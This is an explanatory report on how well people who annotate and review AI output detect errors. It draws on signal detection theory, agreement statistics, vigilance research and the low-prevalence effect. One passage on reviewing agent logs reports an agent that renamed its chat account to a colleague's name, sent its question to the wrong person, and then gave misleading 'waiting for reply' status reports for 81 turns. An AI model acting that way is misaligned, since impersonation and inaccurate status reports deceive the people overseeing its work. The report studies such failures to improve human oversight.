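# Staffing human review of AI: do the cognitive demands of annotation and output checking match the people who do it?

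## What do annotators and reviewers of AI output do, and how is their accuracy measured?

Before an AI system is released, annotators label, rank or grade items, and developers use the results to train or test the system. After release, output reviewers check what it produces and accept, correct or reject it before anyone relies on it. Annotators may be crowd workers, salaried staff or specialists, while reviewers are often the people who use the software.

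Companies seldom publish how they run their systems, so it is hard to establish how common this checking is. The most useful figure comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI agents, meaning systems that carry out a task over several steps using software tools. Between July and October 2025 the researchers surveyed 306 people who build agents, and kept the 86 whose systems were in production or pilot use. Only 31 of the 86 answered the question on evaluation. Of those, 74% (about 23) relied on people to check outputs for correctness and 52% used a language model as a judge; respondents could pick several methods. Many respondents came through the researchers' own networks and events. On a separate question with 60 answers, 68% of the agents ran for ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in. Human checking was clearly common in late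 2025, though the exact percentage is less certain.

Annotators and reviewers face three demands. They need to sustain attention across many similar items. They need to apply a codebook, the written rules for labeling items, consistently from the first item to the last. And they need to notice near-correct outputs, which look right and mostly are, but contain an error that matters. Most tasks involve all three demands, in different proportions.

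### Four typical tasks

Labelling is the oldest of these jobs. An annotator might draw a box around every pedestrian in a street photograph, or mark every private detail in a document. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) is a test of the second task, built from 200 texts. One text contains the phrase "John Hancock Center", which refers to a building, so an annotator who blacks out "John Hancock" as a person's name departs from the target labels. An annotator who knows the rule can settle that case in a second, but the volume of labelling is harder to handle. The median document has 108 annotations, separated by stretches of text that need none, and the researchers showed the 85 people they tested about 25 lines at a time to avoid fatigue. This kind of labelling requires mostly sustained attention.

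Ranking means reading two chatbot answers to the same question and choosing the better one. Developers train chatbots on these choices. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants had to uncover blurred text with the mouse, which let the researchers see what each person read. In one item, a user wanted interesting flavourings for beef patties. One answer proposed a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, while the other rambled about mayonnaise and remarked that people use it as a weapon. One annotator lingered over the weapon remark and chose that answer anyway. Items averaged 356 words, and annotators read less towards the end of the answers, especially the answer they went on to reject. Uncovering text by mouse is slower and less natural than ordinary reading, so people may not skip exactly as much when they read normally.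 Still, ranking also depends on attention, in this case within one long item, and some annotators will never reach an error in the last paragraph of an answer.

Grading against a rubric depends more on the rules. Suppose a chatbot is asked, "How much paracetamol can an adult take in a day?" The rubric awards one point for stating the limit of four grams and another for warning that other products contain the same drug. The answer gives the limit and adds, "Ask a pharmacist if you take other medicines." A strict grader would withhold the second point, while a generous one would award it. Either reading is defensible, but the grader must apply the same one throughout.

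Approving an agent's finished work is the newest task, and it depends most on noticing when an output is only nearly correct. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from one company, about how they review code that agents write. One had approved and shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Others skimmed, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Running and testing code exposes its obvious faults, so the errors left for the reviewer tend to look fine.

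The reviewer of a longer job may also have to read a log of what the agent did. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Each of those status reports looks unremarkable on its own. Wang and colleagues had a language model read the full logs of 95 failed runs, and in 72% of them the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, which a reviewer could in principle have found by reading the log.

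### Scoring a reviewer against known answers

If someone already knows which items are faulty, they can score a reviewer by counting the reviewer's correct and incorrect judgments. For example, a reviewer might check 100 outputs, ten of which contain an error.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output contains an error | 7 hits | 3 misses | 10 |
| Output is sound | 9 false alarms | 81 correct passes | 90 |

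Suppose a reviewer checks 100 outputs, 10 of which contain an error, and flags seven of those 10 along with nine of the 90 sound outputs. The hit rate, the share of errors the reviewer catches, is 70%, and the miss rate is the remaining 30%. The false-alarm rate, the share of sound outputs the reviewer wrongly flags, is 10%. Error prevalence, the share of all reviewed outputs that contain an error, is also 10%. If someone corrects the seven caught errors without introducing new ones, three of the 100 outputs are still wrong, a residual error rate of 3%.

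The reviewer was right on 88 of the 100 items, fewer than the 90 they would have gotten right by approving every item without reading it.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed a better way to score such work: signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception. The theory starts from the idea that every output gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Faulty outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so one can draw them as two overlapping bell curves on a single scale of suspicion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the curves, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) expresses in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero the curves coincide and the reviewer can't tell faulty from sound. The response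 threshold, c, is the point on the scale above which the reviewer calls something an error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the standard formulas to the checking of AI-assisted work:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 70% becomes 0.52. For the reviewer in the table, d′ is 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8, and c is about 0.38. A positive c means the reviewer wants fairly strong evidence before flagging anything.

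The two numbers should be kept separate because poor sensitivity and a badly placed threshold need different remedies. With the same d′ but a neutral threshold (c = 0), the same reviewer would catch about eight of the ten errors and raise 16 or 17 false alarms. They would let fewer errors through, but their overall accuracy would fall from 88% to about 82%. Similarly, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of AI-assisted decisions cannot show whether a tool's design has shifted its users' thresholds if they report only accuracy or how often people go along with the AI.

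The best threshold depends on the ratio of sound items to faulty ones, multiplied by the ratio of the stakes on a sound item to the stakes on a faulty one. In the example there are nine sound outputs for every faulty one. If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, a reviewer with this sensitivity does best by flagging very few items. They would catch fewer than four of the ten errors but judge about 92 of the 100 items correctly. If the stakes on a faulty output are nine times as high, the neutral threshold is best. When errors are rare, an employer who rewards plain accuracy therefore gives reviewers an incentive to let most of them through.

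A short test contains few errors, so a candidate may well catch all of them or none, and the formula for d′ then gives an infinite value. The usual correction adds half a count to each cell, which turns the hit rate into (hits + 0.5) ÷ (errors + 1). This keeps d′ finite but can overstate a person's accuracy. For the reviewer who approved all 100 outputs unread, it gives a d′ of about 0.85, when the true value is zero. Estimates that pool several tests are safer, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends them.

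### Measuring agreement among annotators

Without known answers, the usual substitute is to give several people the same items and see whether they agree. Raw agreement, the percentage of items on which they chose the same label, is easy to grasp and easy to misread, because people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

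The expected disagreement is how often two labels would differ if they were drawn at random from a pool of all the annotators' labels. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a value below 0 suggests systematic disagreement. According to *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, alpha works for any number of annotators and can be used when some labels are missing.

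The correction makes the most difference when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators search 100 chat messages for threats, and each marks five, with one message in common. They disagree on eight messages, so raw agreement is 92%, but they agree on only one of the nine messages that either marked as a threat. Together they assigned 200 labels, ten of them "threat", and two labels drawn at random from those 200 would differ about 9.5% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.095, or about 0.16. If half of all the labels had been "threat", the same 92% agreement would have given an alpha of 0.84.

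Alpha can also mislead, because it is sometimes lower where people disagree less. In the redaction study by Brynjólfsson and colleagues, participants blacked out 5.9% of the stretches they should have left alone. Any two of them disagreed on about 10% of those stretches, and alpha was 0.15. On details that were private or harmless depending on context, pairs disagreed 33% of the time, yet alpha was 0.30. Participants probably shared a general policy of leaving ordinary text alone but made occasional slips in different places. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) traces the long-running dispute over this problem to the chance term, which is based on an assumption about how people would label if they had nothing in common, not on observation. Some statisticians prefer Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that is more stable when one label is much more common than the others.

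Whether to trust alpha or raw agreement depends on whether the goal is to find the rare label. When reviewers are looking for threats or for errors in AI output, a low alpha is a warning even if raw agreement is high.

### Accuracy and agreement are different things

Accuracy compares a person's answers with the correct ones, while agreement compares different people's answers with each other. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024) distinguish stability (the labels do not drift over time), reproducibility (different annotators reach the same result from the same instructions) and accuracy (the labels follow the guidelines and the intended outcome). Researchers ultimately want validity, meaning that the labels capture what they set out to measure, but they cannot measure it directly, so they use agreement as a proxy. Klie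 and colleagues treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient, since annotators who share a misunderstanding will agree on wrong answers.

Some items have known answers. A project manager can mix pre-checked items into the queue, and programmers can run tests. But someone has to produce the answer key, and keys contain mistakes. Klie and colleagues collect estimates of the error rates in several older datasets that researchers long used to score models. These include about 6% wrong labels in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and 24% in TACRED, a test of how well software extracts relationships from text.

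Much of this work has no answer key. The insurance agents that Pan and colleagues studied get feedback only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or late approvals for patients. Chatbot rankings may have no correct answer at all. Participants in the study by de Langis and colleagues matched the dataset's original labels 59% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and their alpha was 0.25. Pairs who disagreed had read almost exactly as much of the text as pairs who agreed, which is evidence against carelessness as the cause. Some of the disagreement probably reflects different ideas of what "helpful" means. Differences in judgment were starker in the redaction study, where some participants blacked out all the details whose privacy depended on context and others hardly any, so a low agreement score there is weak evidence about anyone's skill.

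### What "well matched" means

People are well matched to this work when they have the abilities it needs and can sustain the effort it demands. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers from psychology, computer science and law, supports both conditions. The researchers hold that the knowledge, skills and motivation of people who oversee AI must fit the particular oversight task, and that humans are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring.

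Either condition can fail without the other. The developer who approved code in an unfamiliar language had the patience to read every line, so if they missed errors, it was probably because they could not recognize mistakes in Go. Training or a different reviewer would help, but shorter shifts would not. An expert who reads agent logs all afternoon may start with high sensitivity but miss more errors as the hours pass. A score averaged over the whole session would not distinguish these cases, so a fair test of fit has to record when misses happen as well as how many there are.

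Even a capable reviewer will miss some errors without the right information. Gaube and colleagues list access to that information as a precondition for detecting any error. In the simulated company, for example, the agent was still waiting for Alex Turner to reply when it sent its last message, and a reviewer who sees only that message cannot learn about the renamed account.

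## How long can a person keep checking carefully?

The first evidence on how long people can watch carefully came from radar work. In 1943 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why airborne radar operators in the Royal Air Force were missing German submarines. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, describe the laboratory task he built to imitate the job. A pointer like a clock hand moved round a plain white background in regular steps, and the observer had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps instead of one. Over a two-hour watch, detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline over time the vigilance decrement.

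Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent it. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call during the watch or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement. Urging observers to pay closer attention had no effect.

Later experiments repeated the result with lights, tones and words. Nearly all researchers accept that people detect fewer brief, occasional signals as a long watch goes on, but they still disagree about what changes in the observer.

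### Lost sensitivity or a stricter threshold?

People may miss more errors because their sensitivity has fallen or because their response threshold has risen. The reviewer in the earlier example, who caught seven of ten errors and raised nine false alarms, had a sensitivity (d′) of 1.8 and a threshold of 0.38. If d′ drops to 1.3 and the threshold stays at 0.38, the reviewer catches six errors and raises about 14 false alarms. If d′ stays at 1.8 and the threshold rises to 0.8, the reviewer catches five errors and raises four false alarms. In that second case, overall accuracy rises from 88% to about 91% even though the reviewer misses more errors.

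In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decrement to a stricter threshold, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor measured a fall in sensitivity (d′). A difference in pace might explain the conflict, because Mackworth and Taylor's observers had to respond far more often. In the late 1970s, Raja Parasuraman proposed a more general rule that sensitivity falls only when items arrive quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a remembered standard. He tested the rule by playing listeners 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some had to pick out a tone hidden in a burst of noise, which needs no memory. Others had to notice when a repeated tone was slightly louder than usual. Hits and false alarms fell in every group, as they would with a stricter threshold, but d′ fell only among people comparing loudness at the fast pace.

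The rule did not hold up when See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from studies published between 1980 and 1992. They found some loss of sensitivity in the vast majority, including in slow tasks. Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this loss was a measurement artifact. Many vigilance tasks are so easy that observers raise almost no false alarms even at the start. If observers then become stricter about what they report, hits fall but false alarms can barely fall further, so d′, the measure of sensitivity, drops even if sensitivity hasn't changed. To show this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch a stream of words for four-legged animals, and included lures such as animals without four legs. When they compared responses to only the targets and the lures, they found that people had become stricter but had not lost sensitivity.

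Lapses of attention can also distort the measurements. Someone who daydreams for five minutes gives no responses, right or wrong, so the statistics look as if the person had adopted a stricter threshold and become less sensitive. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one analysis that estimated lapses separately and found more lapses, a stricter threshold and poorer sensitivity, but later studies using the same approach found only lapses and a stricter threshold. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but think it unwarranted to reject them all. The evidence for a stricter threshold is stronger than the evidence for poorer sensitivity, so a drop in false alarms late in a shift may be a warning sign.

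### Why detection falls

*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and Almor, 2025) sets out the main explanations for why attention declines during a task. According to resource accounts, paying attention is hard work that uses up a limited capacity. Attention should therefore fall more steeply when the task is faster or more difficult, and a break should help because the capacity recovers.

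According to underload accounts, the work is so monotonous that people get bored and their minds drift. Performance should therefore suffer most on slow, easy tasks, and making them slightly harder might even help. Many versions add that arousal, the body's general level of wakefulness, falls when little happens. On that view, a telephone call should work about as well as a rest, because either one wakes the observer up.

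Another explanation, the opportunity-cost account, is that people keep weighing the task against other things they could be thinking about. Their attention moves elsewhere because the task no longer seems worth the effort, not because a mental resource has run out. On this account, difficulty and pace matter only insofar as they change how worthwhile the task seems, and feedback or a more interesting task could help as much as a break.

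Breaks could help under any of these accounts, so the effect of pace is better evidence for choosing between them. European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested longer sessions at a working airport for four months (*Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, 2023). They let 22 screeners work for up to 60 minutes while 19 colleagues kept to about 20. Software added images of prohibited items to X-rays of real bags, so the researchers could measure how many the screeners caught. The hit rate held steady at low and average workloads but fell over the session when screeners had many images to inspect per minute. If boredom were the cause, the hit rate should have fallen at low workloads instead.

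The resource account explains the fall at high workload, but a depleted capacity doesn't obviously explain why screeners also got faster as the session went on and sent fewer bags for hand search. Buser and colleagues therefore favour a theory by Rubinstein in which people save effort, perhaps without noticing, by searching less. They also cite an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez. When screeners in that study handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

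Laboratory results do not settle the question either. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, a small experiment, observers did three ten-minute blocks, took a break and then did a fourth. Their sensitivity was lower in the third block than in the first, and it was still lower after the break. A resource account would predict a steeper decline under a heavier workload, but the heavier workload reduced sensitivity throughout without making the decline significantly steeper. Rann and Almor had 123 people detect targets while steering in a driving simulator, and saw signs of overload, underload and shifting priorities. Several causes probably operate together, in proportions that depend on the task.

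### Items that stay on the screen

Mackworth's double jump lasted only a moment, so an observer who glanced away missed it. An annotator whose mind wanders halfway through a chatbot's answer can reread it, because the item stays on the screen until the annotator responds. Broadbent had concluded by 1971 that detections do not decline when signals stay in view.

The largest test of this idea comes from breast screening. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed how 360 specialists in England read mammograms from more than a million women. The specialists set their own pace and mostly chose their own breaks. Registry records showed which women developed cancer within three years, so the researchers could count the cancers the specialists missed as well as those they detected.

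The researchers found no significant fall in the share of cancers detected as specialists read up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. The specialists called back 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th case, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. Their average time per case fell from about 74 seconds to 55. In part of the data, two specialists had read the same cases in opposite orders, and both called back fewer women as they went on, so easier cases at the end of the list cannot explain the drop in callbacks.

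Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no significant fall in cancer detection, but their margin of error is wide enough that, over 200 cases, the odds of detecting a cancer could have dropped by about a fifth or risen slightly. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which they discuss, found that detection fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%. They suspect that specialists in both countries became stricter about flagging cases, and that this reduced detection more in Norway because readers there started from a different threshold and spent less time on each case.

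These results apply best to trained reviewers who read documents or code at their own speed. Mammogram readers in England must examine at least 5,000 women's images a year, and they know that a woman could die if they miss a cancer. A crowd worker labelling tweets lacks that training, and their mistakes are less serious. The results apply poorly to someone who watches an AI agent act in real time and has a few seconds to stop it, because that job is closer to watching a radar screen.

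There is little direct evidence on how annotators' work changes within a single session, so several models rely on assumptions. Tu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd*, built a statistical model in which an ordinary worker's attention rises over the first items and then falls, with a different peak for each worker. The model improved the labels they obtained by combining many workers' answers, but they chose the rise and fall in advance and did not apply it to experts or spammers. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes a system that chooses annotators partly by how tired they are likely to be. Its literature search found no figures for how fatigue affects particular tasks, so the simulation deducted an assumed amount, 2% in one example, each time an annotator passed a fatigue threshold. Jung, Park and Lease did not assume a decline.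 They used each worker's past record to predict whether the next label would be right, and did better than models that treat every label as independent. Quality therefore does vary over time, but it does not necessarily decline.

### Decline over months

People who tire during an afternoon may recover by the next morning. A decline over months would persist after a night's rest, and a worker who does the minimum would produce poor work from the first item. Averaging work quality over a whole project hides the differences between these patterns.

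In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) tested the common belief that crowd workers get worse over long projects. They analysed about nine million photograph annotations made by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other people's questions and answers. The describing task ran for nine months, and the other two ran for three months. To track change over time, the researchers focused on workers who had completed at least 100 tasks and scored them against the majority vote of other workers.

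| Task | Workers with 100 or more tasks | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The quality of the work barely changed. In the checking task, which is the closest to output review, workers got about 25% faster, from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4, and agreed with the majority no less often. This is strong evidence against the idea that repetition must lower quality.

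The study by Hata and colleagues is much weaker evidence about tiredness within a session. It measured time as a share of each worker's whole stay on the task, so someone whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85% during every session would still show a flat line. Workers could also stop whenever they felt tired, and the comparison excluded anyone who quit before 100 tasks. An employee on a fixed shift has less freedom to take a break or quit.

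By contrast, annotators in a recent project agreed much less by the end than at the start. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, their native language, in seven batches between mid-March and late May. Chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Without that correction, two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets at first and roughly 70% by the end.

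Long hours are an unlikely cause. By the sixth batch the students typically took under nine seconds per tweet, which suggests that each of them spent only about ten hours labelling over the whole project. They also labelled the tweets they disagreed on about as quickly as the rest. Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that two of the students slipped into autopilot, because those two increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. But the dataset's labels in random order would form runs averaging about 1.6, so a few more neutral tweets in the later batches could explain much of the change.

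The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the students' labels. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within the same minute and 0.65 when they labelled it more than a day apart. Most of the delay built up in the later batches, as coursework deadlines approached, so any effect of delay is hard to separate from other changes during the term. Students who labelled at the same time may also have been in the same room and talked. The scores measure agreement rather than accuracy, so a lower score could mean that someone's labels got worse or only that the students came to interpret the rules differently.

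That last possibility would help reconcile the two studies. Whether a caption fits a photograph is usually a matter of fact, which a person can check against the photograph each time. Most of the students' disagreements were over whether a tweet was negative or neutral, and a person's idea of what counts as negative can shift over ten weeks without any loss of attention.

### Workers who do the minimum

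Some crowd workers do only enough to get paid, which researchers call satisficing. Hata and colleagues looked for it in the wording of image descriptions. One worker began with details specific to each picture and ended with stock phrases that would suit almost any picture. Every phrase could still be true, so checking accuracy alone would not catch the change. By the researchers' cutoff, about 7% of workers satisficed when describing images and 2% when writing questions and answers.

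Hata and colleagues tested whether the rest were also aiming for the lowest acceptable standard. In their experiment with 1,134 workers, some needed a score of 70% on hidden test questions to have their work accepted, and others needed 96%. Workers who could see that 70% was enough still averaged about 94%. Of the 267 who could see that they needed 96%, 200 stopped once their score fell below it instead of trying harder. This suggests that most people have a usual level of quality and keep to it.

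A worker's first few tasks indicate how accurate they will be later. Among workers who completed at least 200 question-writing tasks, accuracy on the first five predicted accuracy on the last tenth with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 when assuming everyone was average. A worker whose labels are poor in the third month therefore probably produced poor labels in the first hour.

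The hidden questions in the experiment were deliberately easy, however. One paired the caption "A very tall sailboat" with a photograph of a woman in a white dress. Such questions catch workers who click without looking, but a worker could answer all of them correctly and still approve a caption with one small error.

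## Why do people miss errors more often when errors are rare?

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if they can look at each item for as long as they like. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In the best-known demonstration, from 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, a vision researcher at Harvard Medical School, and two colleagues asked untrained volunteers to act as baggage screeners.

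In the experiment described by Wolfe (2016) in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, the volunteers looked at pictures that imitated X-rays of luggage, full of overlapping objects, and said whether each one contained a tool. One condition used a few hundred pictures, half of which contained a tool. The other used 2,000 pictures, about one in fifty of which contained a tool, because 200 pictures would have included only four tools. Later accounts put the rarer condition at one in a hundred. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that detection fell from about 93% when half the pictures contained a target to about 70% when 1% did. Misses therefore rose from roughly 7% to 30%, which matches the four-fold increase reported in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. False alarms were less frequent when targets were rare.

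Vigilance researchers had already found that people miss rare signals. Wolfe found the same for items that stay on the screen, even though people reviewing such items seem to avoid much of the decline in performance over a long session.

Experts show the same pattern. Wolfe and two colleagues had radiologists read 100 mammogram cases, half of them with cancer. They then added the same cases, over many months, to a hospital's ordinary screening work, where only three or four women in a thousand have cancer. Radiologists missed about 30% of the added cancers, more than double the rate in the test. A working clinic differs from a test in other ways, so rarity may not account for the whole gap. Still, Wolfe suggests that rarity could cause perhaps half of the misses in breast screening.

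### Stopping sooner and wanting more evidence

The leading explanation is that when targets are rare, people want more evidence before reporting one and also stop looking sooner. The first change is in the response threshold, c, and the second is in the quitting threshold, which is how long a person searches before deciding that nothing is there. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) trace this explanation to work by Wolfe and Van Wert.

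*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes the stricter response threshold as a bias in where a decision starts. People gather evidence about an object until they have enough to call it a target or dismiss it. When targets are rare, they start closer to dismissing it, so they need more evidence to report a doubtful object.

Eye tracking can help separate the two causes. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes misses in which the screener's eyes never land on the target from misses in which the screener looks at it and still passes the bag. Quitting early causes the first kind, and a strict response threshold causes the second. By analogy, a reviewer checking an AI-written report may quit before reaching the wrong figure in the last paragraph,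 or may read the figure, find it slightly odd and let it go because their threshold is strict.

Habit may add to the problem, because after many images without a target, people can press the "absent" key before they have finished deciding. In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff found that people rarely missed rare targets if they could correct their responses, which suggested that many misses were keypress mistakes. In 2009, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found that people still often missed some types of rare target when they could correct themselves, so habit explains only part of the effect. An undo button would probably help people who approve AI outputs all day correct some keypress mistakes, but not errors they never saw or had decided to tolerate.

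### The same ability with a stricter threshold

The normal-distribution model shows how misses can double without any loss of ability. If Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, then:

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

A reviewer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and a neutral threshold (c = 0) has a hit rate of Φ(1), or 84%, and so misses 16% of errors. The false-alarm rate is Φ(−1), also 16%. If c rises to 0.6, the hit rate falls to Φ(0.4), or 66%, and the false-alarm rate to Φ(−1.6), or 5%. The reviewer now misses 34% of errors, even though their ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones has not changed.

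Suppose this reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, 20 of which contain an error. With the neutral threshold, they miss three errors and wrongly flag about 155 sound outputs, so only one flag in ten is right. With the stricter threshold, they miss seven errors but wrongly flag only about 54 sound outputs, so one flag in five is right. Colleagues who follow up the flags will probably prefer the stricter threshold.

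The same arithmetic applies to software that looks for rare errors. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests programs that look for invented references in research papers. If about 2% of references are invented, only one in every six to ten flags from the best programs is correct. For the programs that flag references most readily, fewer than one in 35 flags is correct.

The stricter threshold can even be the right choice. The formula for the best threshold in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a ratio, β, which in this model equals e raised to the power c × d′. The best c is therefore the natural logarithm of β divided by d′. If a faulty output and a sound one carry equal stakes, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 should behave as follows:

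| Error prevalence | Best threshold (c) | Errors missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 1.95 | 83% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 90% | 0.05% |

Few employers would accept those miss rates, because most think a missed error is worse than an unnecessary check. At 2% prevalence, a threshold of 0.6 is best if the stakes on a faulty output are about 15 times those on a sound one, and a neutral threshold is best if they are 49 times as high. A reviewer who requires more evidence to flag an output as errors become rarer is therefore responding sensibly to the odds, but may be giving far too little weight to misses.

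### The 2026 meta-analysis

In July 2026 Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a low-prevalence search, with targets in 1% to 30% of trials, to a search with targets in 40% to 60%. Most of the low-prevalence conditions fell between 2% and 5%. The researchers reported the differences in standard deviations, as Hedges' g.

The response threshold was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), a very large effect by the usual standards of psychology. Sensitivity was only 0.13 standard deviations lower (interval 0.37 lower to 0.11 higher), so there may be no difference. The shift in threshold grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in prevalence.

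A steady d′ does not rule out early quitting. Someone who stops searching halfway through a picture misses any target in the other half, but also avoids mistaking a harmless object there for a target. Hits and false alarms both fall, which can look like a stricter response threshold. Wolfe considers the shift in threshold an important part of the effect but not all of it.

The average of 1.80 may be too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals favor striking results, though Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are a more likely reason. They also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. Still, the direction of the effect looks secure, since they expect nearly any new study to find a stricter threshold.

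Radiologists and airport security officers did not differ reliably from novices. The data give no reason to expect that experience protects people, though they can't prove that professionals and novices are equally affected. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* links the size of the problem to the searcher's individual traits, and notes that most of the remedies Wolfe's group tested failed.

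Feedback after every item made the shift larger by about 0.97 standard deviations, though the interval is wide (0.08 to 1.86). When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was no target, and people learn to expect none. Summaries at the end of a block of trials made no detectable difference, but all six estimates came from one publication.

This result comes from comparing different studies, which may have differed in more than their feedback, but experiments that varied feedback within one task point the same way. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe asked novices and experts to identify cancerous blood cells, and both groups set a stricter threshold for rare cells when they received feedback. Without feedback, neither group's threshold changed significantly. Song and Wolfe found the low-prevalence effect in a search for road hazards only when drivers learned whether their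 answers were right.

### Rare labels in AI training data

The closest evidence on annotators also uses images of blood cells. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed two experiments in which students labelled cells as cancerous or healthy. The students received no feedback during the main task, but the researchers told them before each block what share of the cells would be cancerous. When that share was 10%, the average student missed 51% of the cancerous cells.

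The effect therefore does not depend on feedback. In both situations, people knew that targets were rare, either from their results or from the instructions. Radiologists also know that cancer is rare, which would explain why they show the effect even though they seldom find out what they missed.

Projects often collect several labels per item and take the majority vote, assuming that individual mistakes will cancel out. When cancerous cells made up 10% of the images, voting increased misses. If each person has a 48.9% chance of recognizing a cancerous cell, the chance that at least two out of three will recognize it is about 48.4%, and it keeps falling as more people vote. When cancerous cells made up a quarter of the images, most students recognized most of them, and voting helped.

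Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where members compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images. The researchers mixed in test images that came with feedback, and varied the share of cancerous cells among those test images. When that share was 20%, people missed around 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. When it was 50%, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Since both groups saw the same mix of unlabelled images, the difference must have come from what people had learned to expect.

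Those misses carried over into the AI systems trained on the labels. When the test images contained 20% cancerous cells, majority votes on yes-or-no labels missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and image classifiers trained on those votes missed 24%.

### When rarity widens a category

Rarity can also lead people to flag more. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots that ranged from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some of the students, who then began to call purple dots blue. This happened even when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer borderline dots blue.

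The same thing happened with threatening faces and with written research proposals, which are more relevant to people who check text. Participants acted as an ethics board and judged 240 proposals. When unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

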